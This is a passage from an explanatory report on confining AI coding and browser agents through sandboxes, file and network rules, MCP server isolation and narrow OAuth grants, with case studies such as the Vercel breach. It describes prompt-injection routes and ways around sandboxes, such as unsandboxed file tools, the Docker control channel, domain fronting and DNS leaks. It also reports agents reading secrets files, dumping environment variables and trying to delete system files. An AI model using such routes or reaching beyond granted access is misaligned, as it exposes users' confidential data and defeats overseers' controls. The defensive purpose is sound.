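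The operating system can do the checking instead. Programs can open files and connect to networks only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block them. For this, coding agents use Seatbelt on macOS, where it is built in, and usually a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that the operating system starts each command from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with reduced permissions, and every process that the command starts inherits them. The Python script is therefore blocked like any other program. A hijacked agent can still access whatever the rules permit, and a flaw in the kernel could expose the whole laptop, because programs inside and outside the sandbox share one kernel. Containers, such as Docker's, have their own files and network settings but normally share the kernel too.

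A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor controls its access to the real machine's memory, disk and network. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls this the strongest separation of the options for Claude Code. A hijacked agent can still use anything copied into or shared with the virtual machine, and any service it can reach over the network.

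The separation can interfere with the agent's work. Wiesen's team rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, partly because Codex has to work on a developer's own files with the developer's own tools. Maya's task would suit a virtual machine well, because summarising three contracts requires little more than the contracts.

### File-path rules

In Codex, a rule gives a path one of three values: "read", "write" (which includes reading) or "deny". Following the format in OpenAI's *Permissions*, the file rules for Maya's task could look like this:

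```toml
[permissions.contracts.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/contracts/alder.pdf" = "read"
"~/contracts/birch.pdf" = "read"
"~/contracts/cedar.pdf" = "read"
```

":root" means the whole file system, and ":minimal" means the system files that common tools need. Three steps determine the result for any file.

1. Find all the rules whose path is the file itself or a folder containing it.
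2. Apply the most specific one.
3. If two rules name the same path, "deny" beats "write" and "write" beats "read".

Only ":root" matches the payroll file, so a command can't open it. Two rules match the first contract, and the more specific one lets the command read it but not change it.

On macOS, Seatbelt compares each request with the rules. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file system, which can leave out the payroll file. Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited Codex, so Wiesen's team created an identity for the sandbox and gave it write permission only in the workspace, the folder where Codex is running. Windows checks every write twice, once against the user's permissions and once against the sandbox's.

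A rule about paths must also handle files that have more than one name. An agent that can write to its own folder could create a link there called "contract.pdf" that points to the payroll file. A check of only the link's name would allow the request. Seatbelt avoids this by checking the path the link leads to. A program might also swap one file for another between the check and the read. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the time of use that the operation reaches the same object.

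Lists of forbidden files are easier to get wrong than lists of permitted ones. Codex can deny every file that matches a pattern, but on Linux and Windows it may have to search for matches before the sandbox starts, and only down to a set folder depth. The rule can then miss a matching file in a deeper folder. If the rules instead deny everything and then permit three contracts, the agent cannot open a new file, wherever it appears.

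Claude Code merges the sandbox settings of the company, the user and the project, and a rule that allows reading a folder overrides one that denies it. The University of Vermont warns that users can therefore widen the agent's access. A company can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore rules from anyone else that allow reading.

### System-call filters

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file, start a process or connect to a network address. On Linux, seccomp can filter these requests.

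1. Before starting a command, the sandbox loads a small filter into the kernel.
2. The command and all its child processes inherit the filter and cannot remove it.
3. At each system call, the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and its raw arguments.
4. The filter allows the call, makes it fail with an error or ends the process.

A filter could, for example, refuse every attempt to create a network connection. But it can't distinguish a contract from the payroll file, or one website from another, because a call to open a file or connect to a site contains only the memory address where the path or destination is stored, and the filter can't read that memory. Sandboxes therefore use these filters to block whole kinds of operation, and rely on other rules to choose between files or sites. On Linux, Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp.

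In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) argue that fixed rules are bound to be too loose or too strict for open-ended software work. Their system intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them. It settles most cases with fixed rules and remembered decisions, and a language model assesses the rest by how safe each call looks and how necessary it is for the task. A refused call returns an ordinary permission error, so the tool can often continue its other work.

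In one test, a tool meant to check a software patch also tried to delete the system file that stores group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent completed its task. An earlier system, which reacted to events after they happened, flagged the deletion as harmful and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks using planted instructions, malicious tools, malicious scripts and poisoned code repositories. The attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time against an unprotected agent and 10.6% of the time against one protected by AgentBouncer. With AgentBouncer, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks, but each took 47 seconds longer and cost about a third of a cent more. Because about one attack in ten still succeeded, a model's judgement is a poor substitute for blocking access to files that someone can exclude in advance, such as payroll.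 It is more useful when nobody can list the files in advance, such as those an unfamiliar build script needs to delete.

### Egress allowlists

Data leaves a sandbox through outbound network traffic, called egress. An allowlist restricts egress to named destinations. In Claude Code, the allowlist works as follows.

1. The operating system blocks the command's direct network access and leaves it one local channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf.
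2. The command asks the proxy to connect to a site by name.
3. The proxy looks up the name in the list. If the name is new, Claude Code asks the user, unless a company's settings tell it to refuse.
4. If the site is allowed, the proxy connects and passes the traffic back and forth.

The first step makes the list binding. Wiesen's first prototype for Windows left direct connections open and pointed programs' proxy settings at a proxy that did not exist. Git and similar tools followed the settings and failed to connect, but any program could ignore them and connect directly.

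When sandboxed commands ran under the user's own account, Windows Firewall could not block such connections for those commands alone. The current version of the sandbox therefore runs them under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account's outbound traffic. Setting this up requires an administrator's permission.

Even a binding allowlist has gaps, because the proxy checks where traffic is going but not what it contains. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com, where an agent could upload data to an attacker's account. Because the built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, a program might also use domain fronting, which means connecting to an allowed site but naming another site on the same hosting network in the encrypted request. A company can prevent domain fronting with its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

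Looking up a site's address can also leak data. If the agent looks up a domain name that contains a salary and ends in the attacker's domain, the attacker's name server may receive the salary even if the agent never connects to the site. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers.

### What coding agents may read by default

By default, both leading coding agents restrict writing far more than reading. The table covers commands that the agents run on the user's own computer.

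| | Claude Code with its command sandbox | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in use | When the user turns it on | By default |
| Reading | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | Almost anywhere |
| Writing | The working folder and its subfolders | The workspace and temporary folders, except some protected settings |
| Network | Approved sites only | Off |

If Maya starts either agent in a folder that contains only the three contracts, the folder limits what the agent can change, but the agent's commands can still read the other 197 copied files, including payroll. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the announcement of Claude Code's sandbox, describes file isolation as a guarantee that the agent can "only access or modify specific directories". Under the documented defaults, that is true of modifying files but not of reading them.

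On Windows, OpenAI had to do extra work to allow such broad read access. Codex runs its commands under separate accounts, which normally could not read Maya's personal folder because Windows keeps users out of each other's files. The setup program gives those accounts read access to her folder and several system folders. Without that access, many simple file reads would fail, and Wiesen writes that the sandbox is supposed to be able to read whatever the real user can.

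Developers have a good reason to want broad default access, since programming tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across a computer. But users can narrow the defaults. Anthropic gives an example configuration that blocks access to the home folder except for the current project, and OpenAI gives a Codex profile that blocks access to everything except the workspace and essential system files.

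Even when the network is turned off for commands, what the agent reads still leaves the laptop, because the agent program sends the commands' output to a model in the cloud. Anthropic notes that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without isolation.

Both companies promote sandboxes partly as a way to interrupt people less often. A user who has to approve dozens of commands may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic doesn't report whether people judged the remaining requests more carefully, so the figure is good evidence that sandboxes make agents more convenient but only indirect evidence that they make agents safer.

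### Closing the exits and leaving the files open

NVIDIA's guidance reflects the same priorities. Its security team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writing outside the workspace.
- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The following measures are only recommendations: preventing the agent from reading files outside the workspace, running the sandbox on a separate kernel, and keeping passwords and other secrets away from the agent.

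The mandatory controls target the most serious attacks that a planted instruction can cause, in which an outsider takes over the machine or steals its data. The rule on configuration files protects hooks, which are commands that many coding agents run automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the hook settings can add a command that runs outside the sandbox later. Under NVIDIA's rule, the agent can't make such a change even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit the file directly.

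This leaves confidentiality with one barrier when it could have two. If the supplier's planted text gets the agent to read the payroll file, nothing stops the read, and the egress rules must block every way of sending the contents out. They can't block the route to the model's provider, and they don't keep salaries out of the summary. Maya may read that summary without harm, but if she passes it to Luis, she could disclose salaries he has no right to see.

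Preventing the read removes all these risks. It also enforces the grant, which covered only three contracts. For an agent that handles confidential files, the read limit should therefore be mandatory too. NVIDIA itself comes close to this when it advises companies implementing the controls to deny by default anything they have not specifically allowed.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues showed the difference with a malicious program that tried to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the program read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. When the sandbox also blocked access to the file holding the key, the program never obtained it, so only this last setup would have enforced a grant that excluded the key.

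### AgentBound: a sandbox for each MCP server

That experiment was part of the evaluation in *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for confining MCP servers. Many of these servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. The system gives each server its own sandbox and works like the permissions of a phone app.

1. The server comes with a manifest, a list of the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network.
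2. At launch, the user turns each ability into a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder or connections to one site.
3. AgentBound rejects any permission that goes beyond the manifest.
4. It starts the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and settings, with a firewall that blocks all other destinations.

For a file server, Maya could approve one folder with copies of the three contracts. The server then could not return a payroll file, even if its own code were malicious.

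The container downloads and installs the server before the firewall rules take effect, so a malicious package that runs code during installation could send out the contents of an approved folder.

Few servers have a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code. About 83% of the servers needed the network, 80% needed to read environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and 74% needed to read files.

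The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, and about three-quarters of the developers didn't reply. The percentages imply that 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the share accepted among the 21 manifests that developers either accepted or rejected.

A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers gave a higher figure, with the two versions agreeing on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (about 96.5%). Because each manifest contains many such decisions, only 28 of the 48 matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had left out an ability. An omission can stop a server from working but doesn't give it too much access. Even a perfect manifest records only that a server reads files, so the user still has to choose the right folder.

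Bühler and colleagues also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and counted nine attacks that the sandbox blocked. One blocked server posed as a Google Maps tool but secretly sent its requests to another address. The sandbox couldn't stop attacks that used only permitted access. In one, a clock tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. Another exploited a flaw in how a server queried a database it legitimately needed.

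Sandboxing slowed the servers only slightly. Starting a server typically took a few hundred milliseconds longer, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. An agent usually starts its servers once per session, so speed is not a good reason to run them unconfined.

### Confining an agent in a browser

Some agents work by clicking and typing in a web browser, where Maya may already be logged in to the drive, her mail and her bank. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading data on another. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that this doesn't restrict an agent, which can read a page on one site and then type what it read into another. The agent needs no passwords because it can use the sessions already open.

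Limiting an agent's clicks doesn't work well because the same click can open one email or delete another, depending on what is on the screen. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from navigating directly to a forbidden site, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Pressing a button, such as one that places an order, produces the same kind of request however the agent reaches it. Each site's developers would publish a map of what its requests mean, along with policies that users can apply, such as a limit on the price of an order. A language model then chooses the policies that fit the user's task. The best models did so with more than 94% accuracy, and the checks increased response time by 7% to 15%.

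ceLLMate considers only whether the policy permits a request. It doesn't track whether a malicious page prompted the agent to make it. It also assumes that the agent can't open local files or change the browser's settings, so something else has to enforce that.

Few websites publish such maps, so COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), has two levels of control. If it has an approved map of the site, it permits only the kinds of request that the agent's plan needs. Otherwise it permits or blocks the whole site.

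In the contracts example, permission for the whole site lets the agent open all 4,000 files in the drive's web interface. Permission for one kind of request may be just as broad, because downloading a contract and downloading the payroll file are probably the same kind of request with a different file number. To limit the agent to three files, the policy has to check that number. ceLLMate's policies can check such details, but only if the site's map specifies where they appear.

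### "What is outside cannot be read"

A sandbox is meant to stop an agent from reading anything outside it, whatever the model has been told. This works only if every route to the data passes through the sandbox's boundary, the agent can't break through that boundary, and the sandbox contains no data beyond what was granted.

Many agents can reach data through routes that their sandbox doesn't cover. Claude Code's command sandbox restricts shell commands, but the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If Maya blocks access to the payroll file only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't open it but the Read tool can. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not enough for an agent working unattended. Running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime puts all these parts behind one boundary. Codex's file rules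 likewise don't apply to MCP servers, app connectors or browser use.

A program outside the sandbox can also act for the agent. For example, an agent with access to Docker's control channel can have Docker, which runs with broad permissions, start a new container with access to Maya's whole disk.

An agent's commands may also run without any sandbox. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if its command sandbox can't start. A company that relies on the sandbox has to change this setting so that the commands fail instead.

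A sandbox's strength depends on the software that enforces it. AgentBound, for example, relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, and a serious flaw in either could let a server escape. Isolation has already failed in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines one such case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

The user or the company is responsible for what goes into the sandbox, and the kernel can't correct a poor choice. If Maya shares a folder of 60 files with a virtual machine, the agent inside can read all 60, however well the machine is isolated. Passwords and access tokens are easier to overlook than documents, because they are often in settings that a program inherits when it starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while the environment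 is being prepared, then removes them before the agent starts.

### A drive token inside the sandbox

Suppose Maya runs the agent in a virtual machine that contains copies of the three contracts. She also gives it a token that can read her drive, in case it needs another document, and allows connections to the drive. If *F* is the set of files inside the sandbox, *T* the set of credentials inside it, and *D*(*t*) the data that credential *t* unlocks at the services the sandbox can contact, the agent's reach is

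*R* = *F* ∪ ⋃<sub>*t* ∈ *T*</sub> *D*(*t*).

The token expands *R* from three files to all 4,000. The virtual machine still protects Maya's laptop, but the agent can download the payroll file from the drive.

The egress rules can't allow a request for a contract and block one for the payroll file, because both go to the same permitted site. Blocking the drive would make the token useless inside the sandbox. But if the agent could contact any other site that accepts uploads, it might leak the token to someone who could use it outside the sandbox.

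Moving the token to an MCP server outside the sandbox doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the agent can still request the payroll file from the server. Confining that server with AgentBound would protect the laptop but not the drive, which the server has to contact to do its job.

The safest arrangement for Maya's task keeps the token out of the sandbox. An ordinary program outside the sandbox downloads the three contracts, places them in a read-only folder and starts the agent with no way to reach the drive. When the agent has finished, the program delivers the summary to Maya and deletes the sandbox, including its copies of the contracts. If the agent needs a fourth file, it has to ask Maya.

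An agent that needs frequent access to a service can instead work through a credential broker, a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic does this for code repositories in the web version of Claude Code. The sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks details such as whether the upload goes to the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. A similar proxy for Maya's drive would have to check which file the agent requests.

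## Overly broad grants: how permission outgrows the task

Keys, tokens and sandboxes enforce whatever someone has permitted. If Maya clicks "Allow" when an app requests access to her whole drive, she has explicitly granted access to the payroll file too, and the drive is working correctly when it returns that file.

Let *N* be the data and operations that a task needs, and *R* the agent's reach, which here includes what it can do as well as what it can read. The grant is sufficient if *N* ⊆ *R*, and overly broad if *R* also contains anything outside *N*. Maya's task needs read access to three contracts today. A token that also lets the agent delete them is too broad in operations, and one that still works next month is too broad in duration.

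Three other failures can also end with data in the wrong hands, but a narrower grant does less about them.

| Failure | In the contracts example | What a narrower grant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad grant | The token opens all 4,000 files, and the agent reads payroll | Put payroll out of reach |
| Stolen credential | A thief copies the agent's token and uses it elsewhere | Limit what the thief gets, but not prevent the theft |
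| Bypassed check | The policy permits three files, but the agent reads payroll with an unchecked shell command | Nothing, until someone closes the unchecked route |
| Misuse of a well-fitted grant | The agent reads only the three contracts and mails the summary to a rival supplier | Nothing, because the task needs every file the agent read |

### Scopes that are coarser than the task

A scope usually can't name the particular messages or amounts a task concerns. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a policy that caps an agent's payments at $500. If the user asks the agent to pay $100, the policy would still let it pay $499. More detailed permission requests help only partly, because some values, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", don't exist yet when the user consents.

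For *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace and compared the access each one requested with what its description implied it needed. Fifty (81%) requested more. The developer often had no narrower option. For example, Uber's AwardWallet feature needs only flight confirmations, but the one Gmail permission that fits covers all of the user's mail. The researchers could not see the apps' source code, so if an app had an undocumented feature, they would overstate its excess access.

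Microsoft's ecosystem has similar problems and is harder to inspect. For *Lost in Permissions* (2026), Longo, Verna and colleagues collected more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365 but could match descriptions with permissions for only 1,069. They grouped these apps by purpose and flagged 139 whose permissions were unusual for their group. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, had permission to read and change every file in the organisation so that it could save mind maps. The project management app monday.com requested permission to change how every employee signs in.

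The method flags unusual permissions, which are not always excessive. It flagged an app called Brochesia for using Microsoft's narrow permissions for a single team, which few developers choose. It missed two notification apps that could read Teams conversations, because many other notification apps request the same access. Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand and say that six had permissions that were hard to justify, but their notes on the individual apps support this for only four.

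Both studies cover office apps in general. Among the AI meeting assistants in the Microsoft data, about a fifth requested more than ten permissions.

Even a developer who wants the narrowest scope may find that there isn't one. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the operations that each permission allows. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones, at least two sufficient grants were minimal, and neither was contained in the other. To read a project's settings in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a developer can choose between these two scopes:

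| Scope | Operations allowed | Of which change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first allows more than twice as many changes as the second, although its narrow name suggests it would limit damage better. The second exposes far more data. Xu built the tasks from the companies' own groupings of operations, so the percentages describe the permission tables, not how often working agents encounter the problem in practice.

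Sometimes one permission clearly allows less than another, but their labels don't show it. An app that lists and creates permission grants in a Microsoft organisation can use a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) or one that reaches 355. Microsoft rates both at privilege level 4. When Xu asked six leading models to pick among minimal grants by name alone, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. Telling them how many operations each grant allowed raised this to 79.9%.

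### Consent screens that reward accepting everything

A user who accepts every permission on a consent screen gets a working tool immediately, but refusing one may break a feature, and the user then has to work out which permission it needed. Any harm from accepting too much comes later and may fall on the user's employer or its customers.

Some installation screens don't tell users what permissions an app will get. Longo and colleagues installed the same Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and Microsoft's marketplace, and only Teams displayed any information about permissions. In an online study with 100 participants, Li and colleagues found that people were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse the narrower, more detailed requests that OAuthHub makes possible than the usual broad ones. A developer who asks for less may therefore win more users, but only if the service offers a smaller permission.

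### Agents that inherit a whole account

Companies give employees more access than they use so that nobody has to wait for permission. An agent that logs in as an employee gets all of that access. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) reports that workers used less than 4% of their access, based on 90 days of data on 2.4 million users of business applications, who held 3.6 billion permissions in total.

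Oso counts a permission as a type of action on a type of resource. If Maya can read 4,000 files and opens one, Oso counts her permission to read files as fully used. The 4% therefore does not measure how many files or records people leave untouched, and the surplus could be even larger by that measure. However, 90 days is too short to show that a permission is unnecessary, since people need some permissions only at the end of the financial year.

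The figure is also best treated as rough. Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions, and the data appears to come from its own customers. The totals work out to 1,500 permissions per user, but the figure in the report's introduction is "hundreds", and the section on destructive permissions still contains placeholder Latin text. The direction of the finding is easy to believe, but the exact percentage needs a published method to support it.

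The password manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data that no one had approved. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to software accounts with too much access.

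These are respondents' own estimates, and many companies keep poor records of what their agents read. 1Password also has a commercial interest because it is building a credential broker for agents. The survey is better evidence that security staff consider excess access common than of how much data is involved.

### One file with many secrets

Permission to read a file covers every line in it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described a case that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file for the one GitLab access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

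The assistant read the whole settings file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. No attacker took part, and each read of the settings file followed the project's instructions.

Here *N* was one token, but the smallest unit anyone could grant was a file. Putting the GitLab token in its own file would have fixed the first problem. Preventing the second would also have required starting the assistant without the other passwords in its environment.

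Developers put secrets in even more exposed places. In *The New .env*, the security company Radware searched public GitHub projects for the instruction files that coding agents read to learn a project's rules. It found hundreds of projects with a live password or access key in such a file, where an agent can hardly avoid reading it.

### Access that outlives the task

An agent often keeps its access after its work ends, because stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials are separate jobs. Li and colleagues note that most services end an app's access only after six months without use, and a few never end it. In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Permissions can also accumulate, as with MCP's step-up requests. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that developers add scopes for new features without removing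 the scopes of discontinued ones.

Arrakis Security looked for forgotten agents among thousands in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. The 180-day figure is better evidence of forgotten agents, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report can be idle for 60 days and still be needed. Even some agents idle for 180 days may be kept for an annual task.

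Nineteen percent of the agents used keys or tokens that never expired. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without verifying who sent the request. An outsider who found that address could start the agent with all its old access. The figures come from Arrakis, a security vendor whose customers may not be typical.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

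Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. Its April 2026 breach began when an employee gave consent to an AI product. Vercel and the product's maker have both published accounts of what followed.

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a consumer product whose agents help users make documents, presentations and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, its mail and document system, appear to have let the employee do this without involving an administrator.

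In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down its consumer product. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. The intruder had probably copied some consumer users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, but Context.ai says it learned this only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied.

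The bulletin from Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's statement together give this path:

1. The attacker used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, and took over the employee's account there.
2. From that account, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account.
3. From the Vercel account, the attacker entered one of Vercel's environments and moved through its internal systems.
4. There the attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted the ones that nobody had marked as sensitive.

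Neither company explains how a token, which normally gives access to data, led to control of the employee's accounts. If "Allow All" included mail, the attacker could have read sign-in or password-reset messages, but that is only one possibility.

The last step depended on whether customers had marked their environment variables, which can include database passwords and access keys, as sensitive. In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says that the company stores all of these variables encrypted. Vercel could still decrypt an ordinary variable and display it, so that the customer could check its value later, but nobody could view a sensitive variable once it was saved. Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* says that only the build process, which prepares a customer's program to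 run, could decrypt a sensitive variable.

Vercel's encryption at rest, like other encryption of this kind, didn't stop an attacker with the right internal access from reading the ordinary variables. The attacker couldn't read the sensitive variables by misusing a display function, because Vercel had none for them.

Vercel first identified a limited number of customers whose variables the attacker had obtained, and later a small number of additional accounts. It told customers to replace any exposed credentials, because deleting a project does not stop a stolen database password from working. It confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

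No agent did anything wrong in either account. The tokens let agents act for their users, so the thief got whatever access the employee had granted the agents.

### Where a narrower grant would have broken the chain

| Link | Narrower grant | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's consent | Only apps that an administrator has approved can connect to Workspace | No token for Vercel's Workspace to steal |
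| The stolen token | Access only to files the employee selects | The thief gets those files, but no mail or other documents |
| The stolen token | Access that ends with the task | The token is useless if the task ended before the theft |
| The employee's Vercel account | No route to customers' variables, unless the job requires one | The attacker gets no further than the employee's own work |
| The stored variables | All secrets marked as sensitive | The attacker can't display their values |

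The security company Averlon recommends the first of these in *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you*. Google lets administrators block every app they haven't configured, and Averlon says doing so would have prevented the employee's authorization. According to Longo and colleagues, Microsoft also changed its recommended settings in mid-2025 to require administrator approval for third-party apps. But requiring approval makes administrators a bottleneck, and a hurried one may approve "Allow All" for the whole company.

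Selecting individual files would probably have helped too, but how much depends on the step from the token to the account, which the companies don't explain. They also don't say what access the employee's job required, so we can't tell whether the permission in the fourth row was excessive or necessary.

The evidence is clearest for the last row, since Vercel reports the exposure only of variables not marked as sensitive. The sensitive setting already existed, but customers had to choose it. Vercel now divides variables into readable "Config" values and write-only "Secret" ones. A team can also make new variables sensitive by default, but according to Vercel's *sensitive env vars* tutorial, this doesn't change existing variables, so someone has to delete and recreate them.

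### The defence of broad grants

Broad access has two serious arguments in its favor. First, nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will need, such as the price schedule in Maya's case or the dozens of files and commands a coding agent may use. Second, narrow grants cause approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests for more access that they learn to approve them without reading. Requests that nobody reads take up time without giving people real control.

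There is good evidence that people approve permission prompts carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

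Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But about 83% of those who saw the command early also approved it, so fatigue explains only part of the problem, and showing fewer prompts would not have stopped most testers from approving the command.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was making auto mode the default setting. In auto mode, a model checks each action instead of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

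Independent surveys have found a similar but less dramatic pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

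In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

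Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period.

Many users avoid permission prompts by granting broad permissions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" expands the agent's permissions without drawing attention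 to the change. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect tiredness, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative approval prompts to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script does.

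All this is a strong argument against relying on prompts, but a weak one for broad grants. If people approve nearly every request, an agent that asks can reach almost as much data as one that doesn't. A limit that nobody can lift with a hurried click protects the payroll file, and it causes no prompts during Maya's task because summarizing three supplier contracts never requires payroll data. The agent may turn out to need a price schedule, but that only justifies letting it ask for one more file, not giving it the other 3,996.

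The defence is more convincing for work inside a project folder, where a coding agent's needs are hard to predict, the files are not confidential and a backup can undo mistakes. Granting access to all of such a folder carries little risk. Practitioners seem to make a similar distinction. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds, while 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data.

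Limits that block legitimate work can also lead employees to create broader grants of their own. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection prevented an assistant from accessing internal documentation. An employee asked whether a separate access token would get around the restriction, and it did. To avoid this, companies have to offer an approved way to get the access people need.

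Having users write the limits in advance is not enough either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent asked, when they were least likely to think about it.

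People may give more thought to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably just poor, so the difference doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous one. Still, Maya can judge which three contracts the agent may read when she is asked in a single question, especially if software has already proposed a narrow answer.

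## Fitting the grant to the task

A person or a program has to decide that Maya's task needs three files and not 4,000. Maya can pick the files herself. Fixed rules can work out which permissions each operation requires, an optimiser can find the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, or a model can infer the permissions from her request. The more of these decisions software makes, the less work Maya has, but the more her protection depends on the software being right.

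### The user picks the files

Maya's act of choosing can itself be the grant. *Beyond OAuth* describes an early version of this idea, access control gadgets, which are small trusted controls in a user interface. When someone drags a file onto an upload gadget, the system treats the drag as permission to upload that file and nothing else. For the contracts, the procedure could be:

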